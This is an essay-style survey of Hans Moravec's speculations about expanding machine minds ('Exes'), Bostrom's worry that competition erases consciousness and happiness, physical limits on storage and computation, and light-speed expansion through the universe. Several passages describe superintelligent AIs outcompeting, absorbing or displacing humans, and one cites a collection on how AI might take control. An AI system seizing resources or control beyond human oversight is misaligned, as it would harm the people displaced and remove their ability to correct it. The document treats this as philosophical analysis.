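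The illusion also slows the person down. Another program has to appear as an animal, a plant or a demon, a piece of data as a book or treasure chest, and an accounting entry as gold coins. The human mind then has to turn these images back into abstract facts. Moravec compared such a person to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins. He contrasted this with a chess program, which uses a compact mathematical description of the game and does not represent wooden pieces or an opponent's stare.

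Moravec expected the person to cut costs first by replacing the body simulation, and the parts of the mind that interpret its signals, with a simpler program. The savings would be large, and conscious experience would stay roughly the same. The person would still experience colours, smells and faces, but the program would supply only the details they noticed.

Moravec thought that images of places and objects were a poor way to handle most information, so a person who relied on them would be tempted to buy programs from the AIs to replace their innermost mental processes, one after another. He thought the final mind might be wonderfully clear and broad in its understanding but could no longer be considered human in any sense.

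The surgery in *After Life* also replaced a mind piece by piece, but each new part had to do exactly what the old one had done, whereas people in the market buy a new part because it works differently. Pattern identity, the view that implied the patient would survive the surgery, is much less reassuring here because the pattern itself changes. A defender could answer that people also change greatly between childhood and old age, though they do not do so by exchanging their mental faculties for more profitable ones to avoid being shut down.

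Moravec originally argued for uploading in *After Life*, where he wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it staring at superintelligent machines that explained their discoveries in baby talk. People would want to be "full, unfettered players". The market lets them take part, but they stay competitive only by giving up, piece by piece, the minds that wanted to do so, which makes the outcome more awkward given his reason for uploading.

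Moravec came to expect stronger pressure on people to change. In 1992, he wrote that a few people might find a niche making "human-flavored art" and that more would feel a great economic incentive to streamline themselves. In the 1997 essay, he called such niches "momentary" and wrote that most people would be "compelled" to change.

### Bostrom's argument that competition can remove what matters

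Moravec described what competition would do to human minds but wrote little about what would be lost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom focused on that loss in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) and returned to it in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The website Qualia Computing reprinted part of that chapter in 2017 as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*

Bostrom's main example is an economy of emulations, which are working computer models of human brains. The blog essay *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) describes this world as billions or trillions of roughly human-sized agents in "brutal Malthusian competition", in which their numbers grow until most can barely support themselves. Exes are larger and stranger than emulations, but they face the same kind of competition.

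The argument assumes that there are many competitors, that no authority can regulate them all, and that digital minds are easy to change. The owner of an emulation could adjust its mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, and would choose whichever mood brought the highest return. Whether emulations are happy would therefore depend on whether happiness makes them productive. Humans evolved their capacity for enjoyment under conditions that will no longer exist, and Bostrom found no compelling reason to think future competition would preserve it.

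Bostrom pointed out that what helped hunter-gatherers on the African savanna may not help modified minds in virtual worlds, so the moderate happiness of people today might not remain useful. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and their recent feelings score about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Cheerfulness may have spread among our ancestors because it signalled good health and good standing in the group. Sullen or anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes might be more efficient in most jobs.

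In the 2004 paper, Bostrom applied similar reasoning to play. Music, dance, humour and sport may partly be ways of showing off abilities that are hard to fake. If minds could prove their abilities with less effort, for example by letting a trusted examiner inspect them, competition might eliminate these activities because they would waste time.

Consciousness might disappear. Bostrom suggested that an advanced machine might be guided by an explicit description of its goals, with nothing that corresponds to pleasure or pain. Emulations might also lose consciousness as they gradually changed until they no longer resembled human brains. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds from Bostrom's text that minds might outsource so much of their thinking that they become less and less distinct as individuals. This closely matches Moravec's humans who buy their inner processes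 from the AIs.

The result could be a society with enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it, which Bostrom called "a Disneyland with no children". *Takeoff & Takeover* (Raemon, 2022), a collection of posts on how AI might take control, opens with this passage. Bostrom allowed that joyful eagerness might be the most productive state of mind for most jobs, in which case the emulation economy could be close to paradise. He argued that nobody knows which outcome would follow, and that a mistake could destroy almost everything of value in the future.

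Moravec would probably have denied that consciousness was at risk. He wrote that even an ordinary chess program has a consciousness of "pure chess", and he called a robot's ability to preview its actions in simulation "a kind of consciousness". If he is right, a society of competing programs would have plenty of conscious experience. Few philosophers would call a chess program conscious, and there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Even if Moravec is right, happiness would still be in danger, because a mind that experiences nothing but chess or accounting has lost most of what people value in their own lives.

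Hanson, who has studied the emulation economy in detail, objects to judging it too quickly. In a reply that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he compares people who reject this future to parents who disown their children. Foragers despised the life of farmers, and farmers despised industrial life. He asks people to see the new era as its typical residents would, learn what they enjoy, and listen to their criticisms of our time. He also thinks this future might contain far more creatures who consider their lives worth living.

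This is a good answer to someone who merely finds the emulations' way of life distasteful. It does not address Bostrom's worst case, a society without consciousness, because nobody in it has a point of view to take. If owners had edited the residents to be content, their contentment would not settle the matter either.

In a discussion below the guide, participants debated the more hopeful view. One argued that poor emulations would not live like slaves, since they could be free of pain, hunger and cold and work in luxurious surroundings. Another answered that emulations that cared about their surroundings would lose out to ones that cared only about the job. The first replied that luxury need not be distracting. If competition leaves even a little slack, pleasures that use few resources can survive, but under perfect competition even a small distraction would be fatal.

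### Would reputation and decency be enough?

In Moravec's account, reputation gives Exes a reason to keep their promises. But an Ex that was miserable or had no inner life could keep promises just as reliably as a happy one, so reputation would do little to prevent the losses that Bostrom feared. It might even remove one reason for happiness to persist. If cheerfulness survived among humans because it signaled good standing, Exes with complete records of each other's conduct would no longer need it.

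In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, J. Storrs Hall goes further, arguing that humans have become morally better because they have become smarter, and that AIs will likewise evolve "unselfish genes" and a morality higher than our own. This would help the latecomers, since an unselfish Ex might spare a neighbour that had nothing to trade. But the evidence comes from humans, who needed one another's labour and shared many instincts, and neither would be true of Exes for long. Hall's argument is also about how machines would behave, and machines that behave well may not feel anything.

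Moravec's constitutions offer a better defence. An Ex could include joy, play or consciousness among the principles it never questions, and keep them through any number of redesigns. Whether it survived would depend on how much of a disadvantage these principles put it at. If a small Ex needed few resources to defend its territory against a much larger one, it could grow slowly, enjoy itself and still survive. But Moravec says that more powerful minds almost always have the advantage, which suggests that a small Ex could not do this.

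Bostrom's own remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government and could contain many different communities, so long as no rival could escape its rules. It could tax or forbid the most ruthless forms of competition and protect minds that used some of their resources to live well. In *Superintelligence*, he also stressed the value of having someone who could intervene if things went wrong, and of a way out for minds whose lives had become worse than death.

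To avoid such concentrated power, one participant in the same discussion suggested treating a person and all their copies as a single political unit with a fixed number of votes and a basic income, so that a unit that copied itself too freely would impoverish only itself. A critic replied that less efficient units would still have to defend their resources against military, political or software attacks by units that spent more on competing. The proposer then assumed a single power that enforced the law between units, but the critic answered that this brought back the singleton.

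Moravec's Earth has something close to a singleton in its inbuilt laws and police clauses. But a singleton would carry the danger that his antitrust clauses were meant to prevent. If it adopted bad rules, no rival would be left to correct them. To protect what Bostrom valued, voters would also have to extend some of their laws into space before the first Exes grew too strong to be forced to obey them. That would mean withdrawing the "absolute freedom" that Moravec offered every emigrant.

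## Turning matter into computation

An Ex at the edge of settled space can grow by moving on to untouched asteroids and moons. One surrounded by neighbours has to rebuild its own matter, or "grow in place", as Moravec put it in *The Senses Have no Future*.

### How a machine becomes a computer

An Ex first rebuilds the parts of itself that do no thinking, turning its limbs, senses and structural bulk into computing elements. Limbs and sense organs are useful on a frontier, where there is rock to dig and danger to notice. In a crowded interior, most dealings are exchanges of information, and the material in an arm could be used to process some of it. Moravec told Blair that inert matter there "is better used for computation than for labor".

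The Ex then shrinks those elements. Smaller components have less inertia, so they work faster on less power, and more of them fit into the same space. The microprocessors of 1997 had about 10 million components. Moravec imagined flat chips with a trillion components and solid blocks with a million trillion, once the parts approached atomic size. The Ex also uses mathematics to compress its programs so they take up less hardware. Each gain in intelligence helps it find the next one, so he expected the process to speed up.

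Eventually the rebuilt bodies link up, and minds move among them as software. An Ex then has no physical boundary, and its identity depends on the information it exchanges and controls. An observer would see almost no movement in the region, although Moravec expected the world inside the computation to be "astronomically rich".

Moravec said that nobody could guess what the final computing elements would be, because physicists had not yet found the exact rules behind matter and space. Machines that knew those rules might arrange matter in highly improbable ways, as a knitter turns a tangled ball of yarn into a sweater. The computer scientist John McCarthy had already raised a similar issue when he refereed *Mind Children* for its publisher. In his letter, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended the book but said that many of its ideas for building nanocomputers, computers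 with parts of nearly atomic size, "involve wishful thinking". He wanted Moravec to acknowledge this more openly.

Moravec's claim that a mature cyberspace would use every bit of its matter in this way is probably too strong. A computer needs parts that bring in energy, carry away heat and replace failed components. An Ex must also be able to defend itself against force, and if it turned its last arm into memory, it could not stop a neighbour that still had one. Moravec told Blair that the cyberspace would rearrange matter "on a very fine scale", so perhaps the computing elements could also do physical work, but some of them would then be used for defence and repair instead of thought.

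The physicist Seth Lloyd starts his paper *Computational capacity of the universe* from the idea that all physical systems register information merely by existing. An asteroid registers an enormous number of bits in the states of its atoms, but nobody can set or read most of them. An Ex that converts the asteroid gains control over those bits. How much anyone could store in the asteroid therefore depends on how finely they can control its matter.

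### The estimate of 1992

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec made a deliberately cautious estimate, using only conventional physics and allowing 100 atoms for each bit. He assumed that a person with a simulated body and surroundings would need 10¹⁸ bits, so a city of a million people would need 10²⁴. He calculated that the solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms.

10⁵⁶ atoms ÷ 100 atoms per bit = 10⁵⁴ bits

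10⁵⁴ bits ÷ 10²⁴ bits per city = 10³⁰ cities

That is 100 million cities for every star in the visible universe, which by his count has 10²² stars. With 10¹¹ stars in a galaxy, each galaxy would have room for 10⁴¹ cities, and the visible universe, with 10¹¹ galaxies, would have room for 10⁵². Moravec wrote 10⁵¹, though a factor of ten matters little in an estimate this rough. His web page, which has lost its superscripts, prints this as "1051", but the copy that Asbahr posted in 1992 has the same exponent, so the slip appears to be in Moravec's text.

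At this density, a person and their surroundings would fit into about two milligrams of carbon, and the city into about two kilograms.

Moravec's total for the solar system assumes, though he did not mention it, that the Sun would be taken apart. The Sun contains more than 99 per cent of the solar system's mass, so it would have to supply the matter for nearly all the cities. The planets, moons and asteroids alone would provide about 10²⁸ cities. Earth has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, a millionth of the number Moravec gave for the solar system, so leaving Earth intact would barely reduce the cyberspace's capacity.

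### The Bekenstein bound

By 1997, Moravec was also considering whether an atom might store more than one bit. He suggested converting its mass into many low-energy photons, or particles of light, each storing one bit. The less energy each photon has, the more photons the same mass yields. But lower-energy photons have longer wavelengths, so they take up more space, take longer to access and must be kept colder.

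For the ultimate limit, Moravec used a result by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who reached it by thinking about black holes. An object that falls into a black hole takes its entropy with it. Entropy measures how many different internal states an object could be in, and so how much information it could hold. If the total entropy of the universe never decreases, the black hole must gain at least as much entropy as the object had. This limits the entropy of an object with a given size and energy. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) writes out the limit in ordinary physical units. Converted into bits, it is:

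I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here I is the number of bits, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, and E is the object's total energy, including the energy of its mass. ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and c is the speed of light. For an object at rest, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits multiplied by its mass in kilograms and its radius in metres.

The table compares the results of this formula with the values Moravec gave in 1997.

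| Object | Mass | Radius | Limit from the formula | Moravec's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen atom | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ kg | 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ m | 2.3 × 10⁶ bits | 10⁶ bits |
| Human body | 70 kg | 0.9 m | 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ bits | 10⁴⁵ bits |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 6.4 × 10⁶ m | 1.0 × 10⁷⁵ bits | 10⁷⁵ bits |
| Solar system, out to Neptune | 2.0 × 10³⁰ kg | 4.5 × 10¹² m | 2.3 × 10⁸⁶ bits | 10⁸⁶ bits |

Moravec's arithmetic holds up well, but he gave two different limits for a hydrogen atom. In the 1992 essay it was "about a megabyte", or eight million bits, and in 1997 it was a million bits. The formula gives about 2.3 million bits for the usual atomic radius. The radius would have to be about three and a half times larger to give a megabyte.

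An atom has no sharp edge, so its radius is partly a matter of choice. Page (2018), in *The Bekenstein Bound*, points out that this is a problem for the bound. The probability of finding the electron far from the nucleus falls off quickly but never reaches zero, so no finite sphere fully encloses the atom. Page also describes cases that seem to break the bound, such as light in a space filled with many parallel metal plates. Bekenstein usually answered that the calculation must include the energy of the plates.

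Page found other violations in extremely weak quantum states, even when he counted the total energy. The physicist Horacio Casini avoided these problems by defining entropy and energy differently, which let him prove a version of the bound. *The emergence of time* (2019) builds on Casini's work to give a more general derivation. Page's weak states have far less energy for their size than a hydrogen atom, so they do not affect the values in the table.

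Moravec's largest value, 10¹²² bits for the visible universe, is less secure. Bekenstein's *How does the entropy/information bound work?* states the bound for complete systems whose own gravity is weak. The visible universe doesn't meet this condition, so the formula doesn't support Moravec's figure.

Moravec estimated that the world's population at the time would fit into 10²⁸ bits. He concluded that the 10⁴⁵ bits of a single human body could hold all the life of a thousand inhabited galaxies. The same space could instead hold 10¹⁵ separate minds, each 10¹⁵ times as large as a human one. This assumes that someone can reach the bound, and the bound does not provide a way to do so.

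The figures for the atom and the body also describe very different arrangements of matter. Seventy kilograms of hydrogen contains about 4 × 10²⁸ atoms. At 2.3 million bits each, they would hold about 10³⁵ bits, one ten-billionth of the limit for the whole body, because the limit grows with radius as well as mass. To approach 10⁴⁵ bits, an Ex would have to break up the atoms and let their energy fill the whole space, rather than just pack information into each atom.

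### One kilogram in one litre

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd calculated how much information a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could store. The table compares his results with Moravec's cautious assumption and the Bekenstein bound.

| Method of storage | Bits in one kilogram and one litre |
|---|---|
| Moravec's 100 atoms per bit | 10²³ |
| One bit per atomic nucleus | 10²⁵ |
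| All the mass converted into radiation | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Bekenstein bound | 1.6 × 10⁴² |

Ordinary matter storing one bit per nucleus would still fall short of the bound by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Lloyd saw no physical reason a computer could not store a bit on each atom, and small quantum computers already did so in 2000. Moravec's assumption of 100 atoms per bit is therefore modest.

To store more than this, a computer would have to convert its mass into energy. To reach Lloyd's figure for radiation, it would have to be at nearly 600 million degrees, and he compared its memory to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". Nobody knows how to control a computer in that state. Even then, the computer would store only about one part in 10¹¹ of what the Bekenstein bound allows. Page's formula for hot radiation gives the same capacity as Lloyd's.

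Moravec's idea of one bit per photon doesn't close this gap. Only a few wave patterns fit into a litre at the longest wavelengths, and photons in the same pattern are indistinguishable, so adding more of them stores very little extra information. Shorter waves allow many more patterns, but each photon uses more energy. Lloyd's figure already reflects the best compromise between the number of patterns and the energy per photon.

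New particles would not help much either. In Lloyd's formula, 10,000 times as many kinds of low-mass particle would increase the capacity only tenfold. Reaching the bound this way would take about 10⁴⁴ times as many kinds. Moravec hoped superintelligent machines would find much better arrangements, and nobody can rule this out, but he needed an improvement far beyond what known matter or radiation offers.

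With these lower figures, the matter in a human body could still store about 700 million people and their surroundings at one bit per nucleus. As pure radiation, it could store several hundred thousand times Earth's present population. The figure of a thousand galaxies depends on the least supported part of the estimate.

Lloyd's results also suggest that denser matter does not always make a better computer. Compression shortens the distance between parts, but beyond a certain point it also reduces memory. A kilogram of matter collapsed into a black hole would reach the Bekenstein bound for its new size. But its radius would be only about 10⁻²⁷ metres, so it would store about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, far fewer than the same kilogram of ordinary matter.

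Growth in place has a limit. A laptop in 2000 stored about 10¹⁰ bits. If capacity doubled every two years, as it had over the previous half century, a laptop would reach one bit per nucleus in about a century and Lloyd's limit for radiation some 40 years later. These are short periods for immortal machines. Once an Ex had made full use of its own matter, it would need outside matter to expand further, and its neighbours would already own everything nearby. The conversion would therefore only postpone the struggle over territory.

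### Energy and heat

Moravec expected computation in the mature cyberspace to use as little energy as possible, but his estimates of capacity cover only storage. A stored mind has to be run in order to think, and an Ex that runs minds must also power and cool them.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. The minimum for each bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer can avoid giving off this heat if every step is reversible, meaning that the state after the step determines the state before it. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run entirely in reversible steps, so in principle a computer could think without giving off heat.

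Computers make errors, and removing an error means erasing information. Lloyd calculated what this would mean for his one-kilogram computer running at the highest speed physics allows, about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To avoid overheating, it would have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd concluded that such a computer would have to run more slowly.

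Moravec's cautious estimate also has an energy problem. His 10³⁰ cities have 10³⁶ inhabitants, and he took each human mind to need ten trillion instructions a second. If each instruction erases 100 bits at room temperature, a mind needs only about three millionths of a watt, but 10³⁶ minds need nearly 8,000 times the Sun's output, not counting the power for their simulated bodies and surroundings. In the same estimate, Moravec also has the Sun taken apart for building material.

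Reversible computing could greatly reduce the demand for energy. So could running at a lower temperature, because erasing a bit then takes less energy. But cold objects radiate heat much more slowly. A computer at a tenth of room temperature would produce a tenth of the heat but need about a thousand times the surface area to radiate it.

A computer's shape also affects how well it can cool itself, because heat arises throughout its volume but can escape only through its surface. If a solid computer doubles in every dimension, it has eight times the computing matter but only four times the surface. A very large computer would probably have to spread out into thin layers or separate pieces, which would increase the distances its signals had to travel.

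### Faster thought and longer distances

Moravec noticed that faster thinking would make those distances seem longer still. If all the minds in a region sped up equally, they would notice no change in one another. But messages still couldn't travel faster than light, so the minds would have more thoughts while waiting for them.

Denser storage adds to the effect, because more "cyber-stuff" lies between any two points. In the 1992 essay, Moravec compared this to the older steady-state theory of the universe, in which new matter appears as space expands and keeps the average density constant. He saw the change as a gain, since the inhabitants would have more time and more to explore in the same physical space.

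Moravec suggested that a mind in very fast hardware might experience a year in one second, a speed-up of about 30 million times. A message to the other side of Earth would then take at least two weeks of subjective time. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a message there would take more than a year, and the sender would wait over two and a half years for a reply. A message from Earth to the Sun would take about 500 subjective years, and one from the Sun to Neptune about 15,000.

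These delays make it difficult for one mind to occupy a large region. A signal can cross a human brain in roughly a hundredth of a second. If a mind ran 30 million times faster and kept its parts equally well coordinated, light could travel only about ten centimetres in the corresponding time, so the whole mind would have to be about the size of a human brain.

Lloyd found a similar problem in his one-litre computer. At full speed, each bit could change about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine, so parts on opposite sides would have to work mostly independently. Even in ordinary matter, a bit could change hundreds of thousands of times in that time. A black hole is compact enough for its parts to work together, but it has very little memory for its mass.

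A large mind could stay unified by thinking slowly. If it filled the space inside Neptune's orbit and exchanged as many signals per thought as a human brain does, a thought that takes a person one second would take it about five weeks. In that time, a fast mind in the same region would experience about three million years. The large mind could not supervise its fast parts from moment to moment, so it would have to leave most decisions to them and rely on rules that rarely changed, as an Ex relies on its constitution.

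Moravec accepted part of this. He described minds with pieces in several places and personalities that spread to their neighbours at the speed of light. But he wrote that some boundaries would remain because of distance, incompatible ways of thinking or deliberate choice. In the interview with Blair, he said it would be hard to separate an individual from a community.

A personality could not spread instantly by light-speed message, even over short distances, because a mind contains a great deal of data. Lloyd pointed out that a computer with 10²³ bits of memory would take thousands of years to read it one bit at a time at a trillion bits a second. A human mind of 10¹⁵ bits would take about 17 minutes to send at that rate. To a recipient who experienced a year every second, the wait would feel like a thousand years. More parallel channels would shorten the transmission but not the signal's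 travel time.

The "Mind" in Moravec's bubble is therefore probably a population of separate minds, at least while its members compete to think faster. In his 1978 essay, he imagined the whole universe as a single thinking entity. Such an entity would have to wait billions of years for signals from its most distant parts.

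## Expansion through the universe at nearly the speed of light

Moravec expected machines to spread through the universe in two waves. In the first, robots travel from star to star in a "boundless land rush", turning raw matter into machines that continue the expansion. The second wave starts behind them, where crowded machines rebuild their matter into cyberspace. In 1997 he wrote that the advantage of cyberspace over physical bodies would eventually "overwhelm even on the raw expansion frontier". The conversion then overtakes the robots, and the two waves become the bubble of Mind. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that the robots "disappear in a wake of increasingly pure thinking stuff".

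### The missing step

Moravec did not explain how computation could act on matter it had not yet reached. This is not much of a problem inside the robots' territory, because the robots are already computers with communication links between them. A program can pass from one to the next at the speed of light and start rebuilding each one from within. Nothing beyond the last robot can receive the program, so a beam of light carrying a complete mind would only slightly warm a bare asteroid.

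Someone therefore has to send a machine to the asteroid first, and because the machine has mass, it must travel slower than light. The second wave can catch up with the first but cannot pass it, so the bubble can grow only as fast as its fastest probes. With good enough spacecraft, that may still be close to the speed of light.

A bubble could, however, spread at exactly the speed of light to places where someone else had already built a receiver. In *Mind Children*, Moravec considered the danger that people might pick up a radio message from space containing an intelligent program and run it on their own computers. The bubble could spread this way only to civilisations that listened for radio signals and ran the programs they received.

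Probes also lose time when they stop to build their successors. If a probe travels at 0.99c (99 per cent of the speed of light) to a star 4.24 light years away, and its colony takes ten years to launch the next probe, the front advances at an average of only 0.30c. With jumps of 1,000 light years, the average rises to 0.98c. A front moving at nearly the speed of light would therefore have to skip most of the stars in its path and leave the rest to later probes.

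### How much warning the bubble would give

Moravec wrote that the bubble would travel "as fast as any warning message". This is exactly true only at the speed of light, which no probe can reach. Light from a distance d arrives after a time d/c, and a front moving at a speed βc arrives after d/(βc). The warning time is the difference between them:

warning time = d/c × (1/β − 1)

| Distance at which the front becomes visible | Warning at 0.5c | Warning at 0.9c | Warning at 0.99c |
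|---|---|---|---|
| 4.24 light years (the nearest star) | 4.2 years | 5.7 months | 16 days |
| 1,000 light years | 1,000 years | 111 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

An expansion front from the nearest star would give less than a day's warning only if it moved faster than about 0.9994c. Moravec's phrase therefore suits a very fast front seen from nearby, but is a poor description of one that moves at half the speed of light or is seen from another galaxy.

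The formula gives the longest possible warning, because the front must do something visible and someone must notice it. To get a hundred years' warning, people would have to see a front moving at 0.5c from 100 light years away, or one moving at 0.99c from 9,900 light years away. *Hidden universal expansion* suggests that an expanding civilisation would have a reason to hide, because people with that much warning might rush to build advanced AI, surround the Sun with solar collectors and launch escape ships that the civilisation could never catch. The civilisation might therefore delay large, visible projects until it had surrounded every other civilisation. But hiding means leaving resources unused for a while, which would put an Ex at a disadvantage in a race with other Exes.

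Some of Moravec's latecomers leave the solar system in starships to avoid absorption by older Exes. To stay ahead of the expanding front for long, they would need to travel nearly as fast as it does. If the front moved at 0.99c, a ship that left 100 years earlier at 0.9c would be overtaken 1,000 years after the front set out. A ship with the same head start travelling at 0.98c would stay ahead for 9,800 years.

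### What a race to the frontier selects for

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) examines how this kind of race would affect the racers. Hanson imagined "seeds" that travel to the "oases" around stars, grow into colonies and launch new seeds. If nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed oases, only the colonists with the highest sustainable average speed stay near the leading edge. Colonists who stop to enjoy their oasis or save its resources fall behind. Whatever the first colonists wanted, those at the frontier after many generations will behave as if speed were their main goal.

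Moravec also expected competition at the frontier, but he described it mostly as increasing intelligence. In Hanson's model, colonists may use up a star system's resources to launch the next seeds a little faster. Intelligence helps them only if it makes the seeds faster or more numerous.

Property rights might prevent this waste, but they would be hard to enforce. When Wei Dai raised the idea on a mailing list, Hanson replied that any effective enforcement would slow colonisation, and that the resources needed to catch a colonist who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with the colonist's lead. Laws would therefore have to be in force before the fastest probes left. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Moravec's Exes coordinate only through reputation and bargaining,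 so his frontier would be closer to Hanson's uncoordinated race.

The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) illustrates what is at stake with two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into large numbers of happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. How much the Locusts gain depends on how close together the two civilisations begin. If each place belongs to whoever arrives first, the faster side eventually surrounds the slower one and confines it to a sphere of radius

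kd/(1 − k²)

where d is the distance between the starting points and k is the slower speed divided by the faster. Suppose that the Locusts travel at 0.99c and the Eudaimonians at 0.98c. The sphere then has a radius about 49 times the starting distance. If the two began a billion light years apart, the sphere would be larger than the region that either could ever reach, and the Eudaimonians would get nearly half of that region. If they began ten million light years apart, the Eudaimonians would get only about 0.003 per cent of it. Moravec's Exes all start from one solar system, so even a very small difference in speed would give the fastest of them almost everything.

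But a civilisation that wants happy lives can launch its probes at full speed and create those lives later from the matter the probes claim. Wei Dai suggested to Hanson that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders and leave the interior almost untouched, but Hanson doubted that this would last long. The Eudaimonians' best chance is therefore to expand like Locusts first and then defend what they have claimed, which would require their values to stay the same along the way.

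Whether values survive depends partly on the number of probe generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make many short trips, so selection can act on each new generation. If settlers instead sent probes directly to distant galaxies, there would be few generations and limited pressure to change. Natural selection would have almost no opportunity to alter an Ex's constitution if a probe carried it a billion light years in one flight.

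### The energy and reach of long-distance probes

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013) developed this direct method in *Eternity in six hours*. In their plan, a civilisation in one solar system sends probes straight to every galaxy it can reach. Each probe copies itself on arrival and sends the copies to every star in that galaxy. The "six hours" of the title is the time the Sun takes to give off the energy needed for the launches.

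The Sun emits about 8 × 10³⁰ joules in six hours. With no losses, this energy could accelerate about 15 billion tonnes to 0.99c, or nearly 600 billion tonnes to 0.5c. Even if most of the energy were lost, the project would be small for a civilisation that had surrounded its star with solar collectors.

The table shows the energy required and the distance reached at different speeds for probes that leave today and then coast. Dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, is assumed to be constant and to make up 70 per cent of the universe's energy.

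| Launch speed | Energy per kilogram launched | Present distance of the furthest reachable galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules | 4.3 billion light years |
| 0.8c | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ joules | 8.0 billion light years |
| 0.99c | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules | 14 billion light years |

Probes launched at 0.99c need about 39 times as much energy as probes launched at 0.5c, but they can reach about 36 times as many galaxies. Coasting probes lose speed relative to the galaxies around them as the universe expands. Launching new probes at full speed from each galaxy would therefore extend the expansion further, to about 16 billion light years at 0.99c.

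High speed also makes the journey more dangerous and increases the fuel needed to stop. At 0.99c, a one-milligram grain of dust would hit the probe with the energy of about 130 tonnes of TNT. To stop from that speed, even a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into light would need 13 kilograms of fuel for each kilogram it delivered. From 0.5c, it would need only 0.7 kilograms.

### Why the sky shows no such expansion

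If one solar system could settle the reachable universe with a few hours of its star's energy, then any civilisation in a very large region could have done so already. The lack of visible aliens was already a puzzle, usually called the Fermi paradox. Hanson (1998) argued in *The Great Filter* that, because space near us seems dead, any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of giving rise to lasting, expanding life. At least one step from dead matter to such life must therefore be extremely unlikely, and Hanson asked how many of these steps humanity has already passed.

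The possibility of travel between galaxies makes the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, harder to resolve. A civilization that began expanding at 0.99c a billion years ago could have reached us from any of millions of galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that this makes some explanations less likely, such as the idea that aliens are common but happen to be missing from our galaxy, and others more likely, such as cosmic disasters that typically destroy intelligent life or its ancestors.

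Hanson later proposed another reason for the empty sky. SelfAwarePatterns' *Aliens and intergalactic spheres of influence* (2021) explains that Hanson calls a civilization "grabby" if it expands aggressively and uses up the resources it finds. It would surround most of the stars in its galaxies with solar collectors, so the galaxies would look dim except in infrared light. Astronomers should easily notice this, but if the civilization expands almost as fast as light, the dimming would become visible only shortly before the civilization arrived.

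The faster an expansion moves, the fewer observers can see it before it reaches them. If its front travels at a fraction β of the speed of light, the front has covered a distance βR when light from the start of the expansion has covered R. Observers who can see the expansion but are still outside it therefore occupy a fraction 1 − β³ of the volume the light has reached. That is 87.5 per cent at 0.5c, 27 per cent at 0.9c and 3 per cent at 0.99c. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded that a search for alien signals could succeed only in a "tiny cosmic window", after the light has arrived and before the front does.

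The empty sky is therefore much better evidence against slow expansions than against fast ones. Our survival shows that no fast expansion has reached us, but it doesn't show how common they are elsewhere, because nobody could have evolved in the places they had converted. Moravec's account weakens the evidence further, because he thought an absorbed planet might continue as a simulation whose inhabitants noticed no change. Those inhabitants might also see an empty sky.

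Hanson's 1998 colonisation model gave a different explanation, which conflicts with Moravec's second wave. It predicted that colonists would rush on, leaving lone oases like ours among large quiet regions with vast unused resources. Hanson also suggested on the mailing list that a wave might once have passed through our region and not stayed long. In Moravec's account, refinement continues in the interior until every bit of matter does useful work, so if both waves had come through, the planets and asteroids would no longer be ordinary rock.

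### When two bubbles meet

Olson (2016) studies how much of the universe an expanding civilisation could occupy, but leaves open what it would do to the galaxies it reaches. In models of this kind, bubbles of occupied space appear at random and grow until they meet, like bubbles of steam in boiling water. If they appear rarely, each can become enormous before it reaches another.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec guessed that two expanding civilisations might merge if they met, but he called the guess "presumptuous". In the version he adapted from *Mind Children*, he wrote of a "negotiated merger" that would require only a way to translate between the two sides' memories. He gave no reason why they would agree to merge instead of fighting over the boundary. In the 1978 essay, he also listed several dangers to a civilisation that held back its own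 progress, including invasion by a culture from the stars that had not done so.

By 1997 Moravec expected more powerful minds to overcome their neighbours almost every time, and his argument would apply to strangers too. Minds in two equally matched bubbles would have more reason to bargain, but very little time. If the two fronts approach each other, each moving at 0.99c, light that leaves one when they are 1,000 light years apart reaches the other only two and a half years before they meet. Advice from minds deep inside each bubble would arrive far too late. Minds at the frontier would have to follow whatever rules they had brought with them, and a race for speed is unlikely to favour patient negotiators.

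### The Omega Point

In *Robot*, the expansion ends in the Mind Fire. Moravec explains the reasoning behind this ending in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), an essay that appears to come from the book's last chapter. He argues that, under a suitable interpretation, anything could count as a simulation of any possible world. All possible worlds would then be equally real, and something must make ours stand out.

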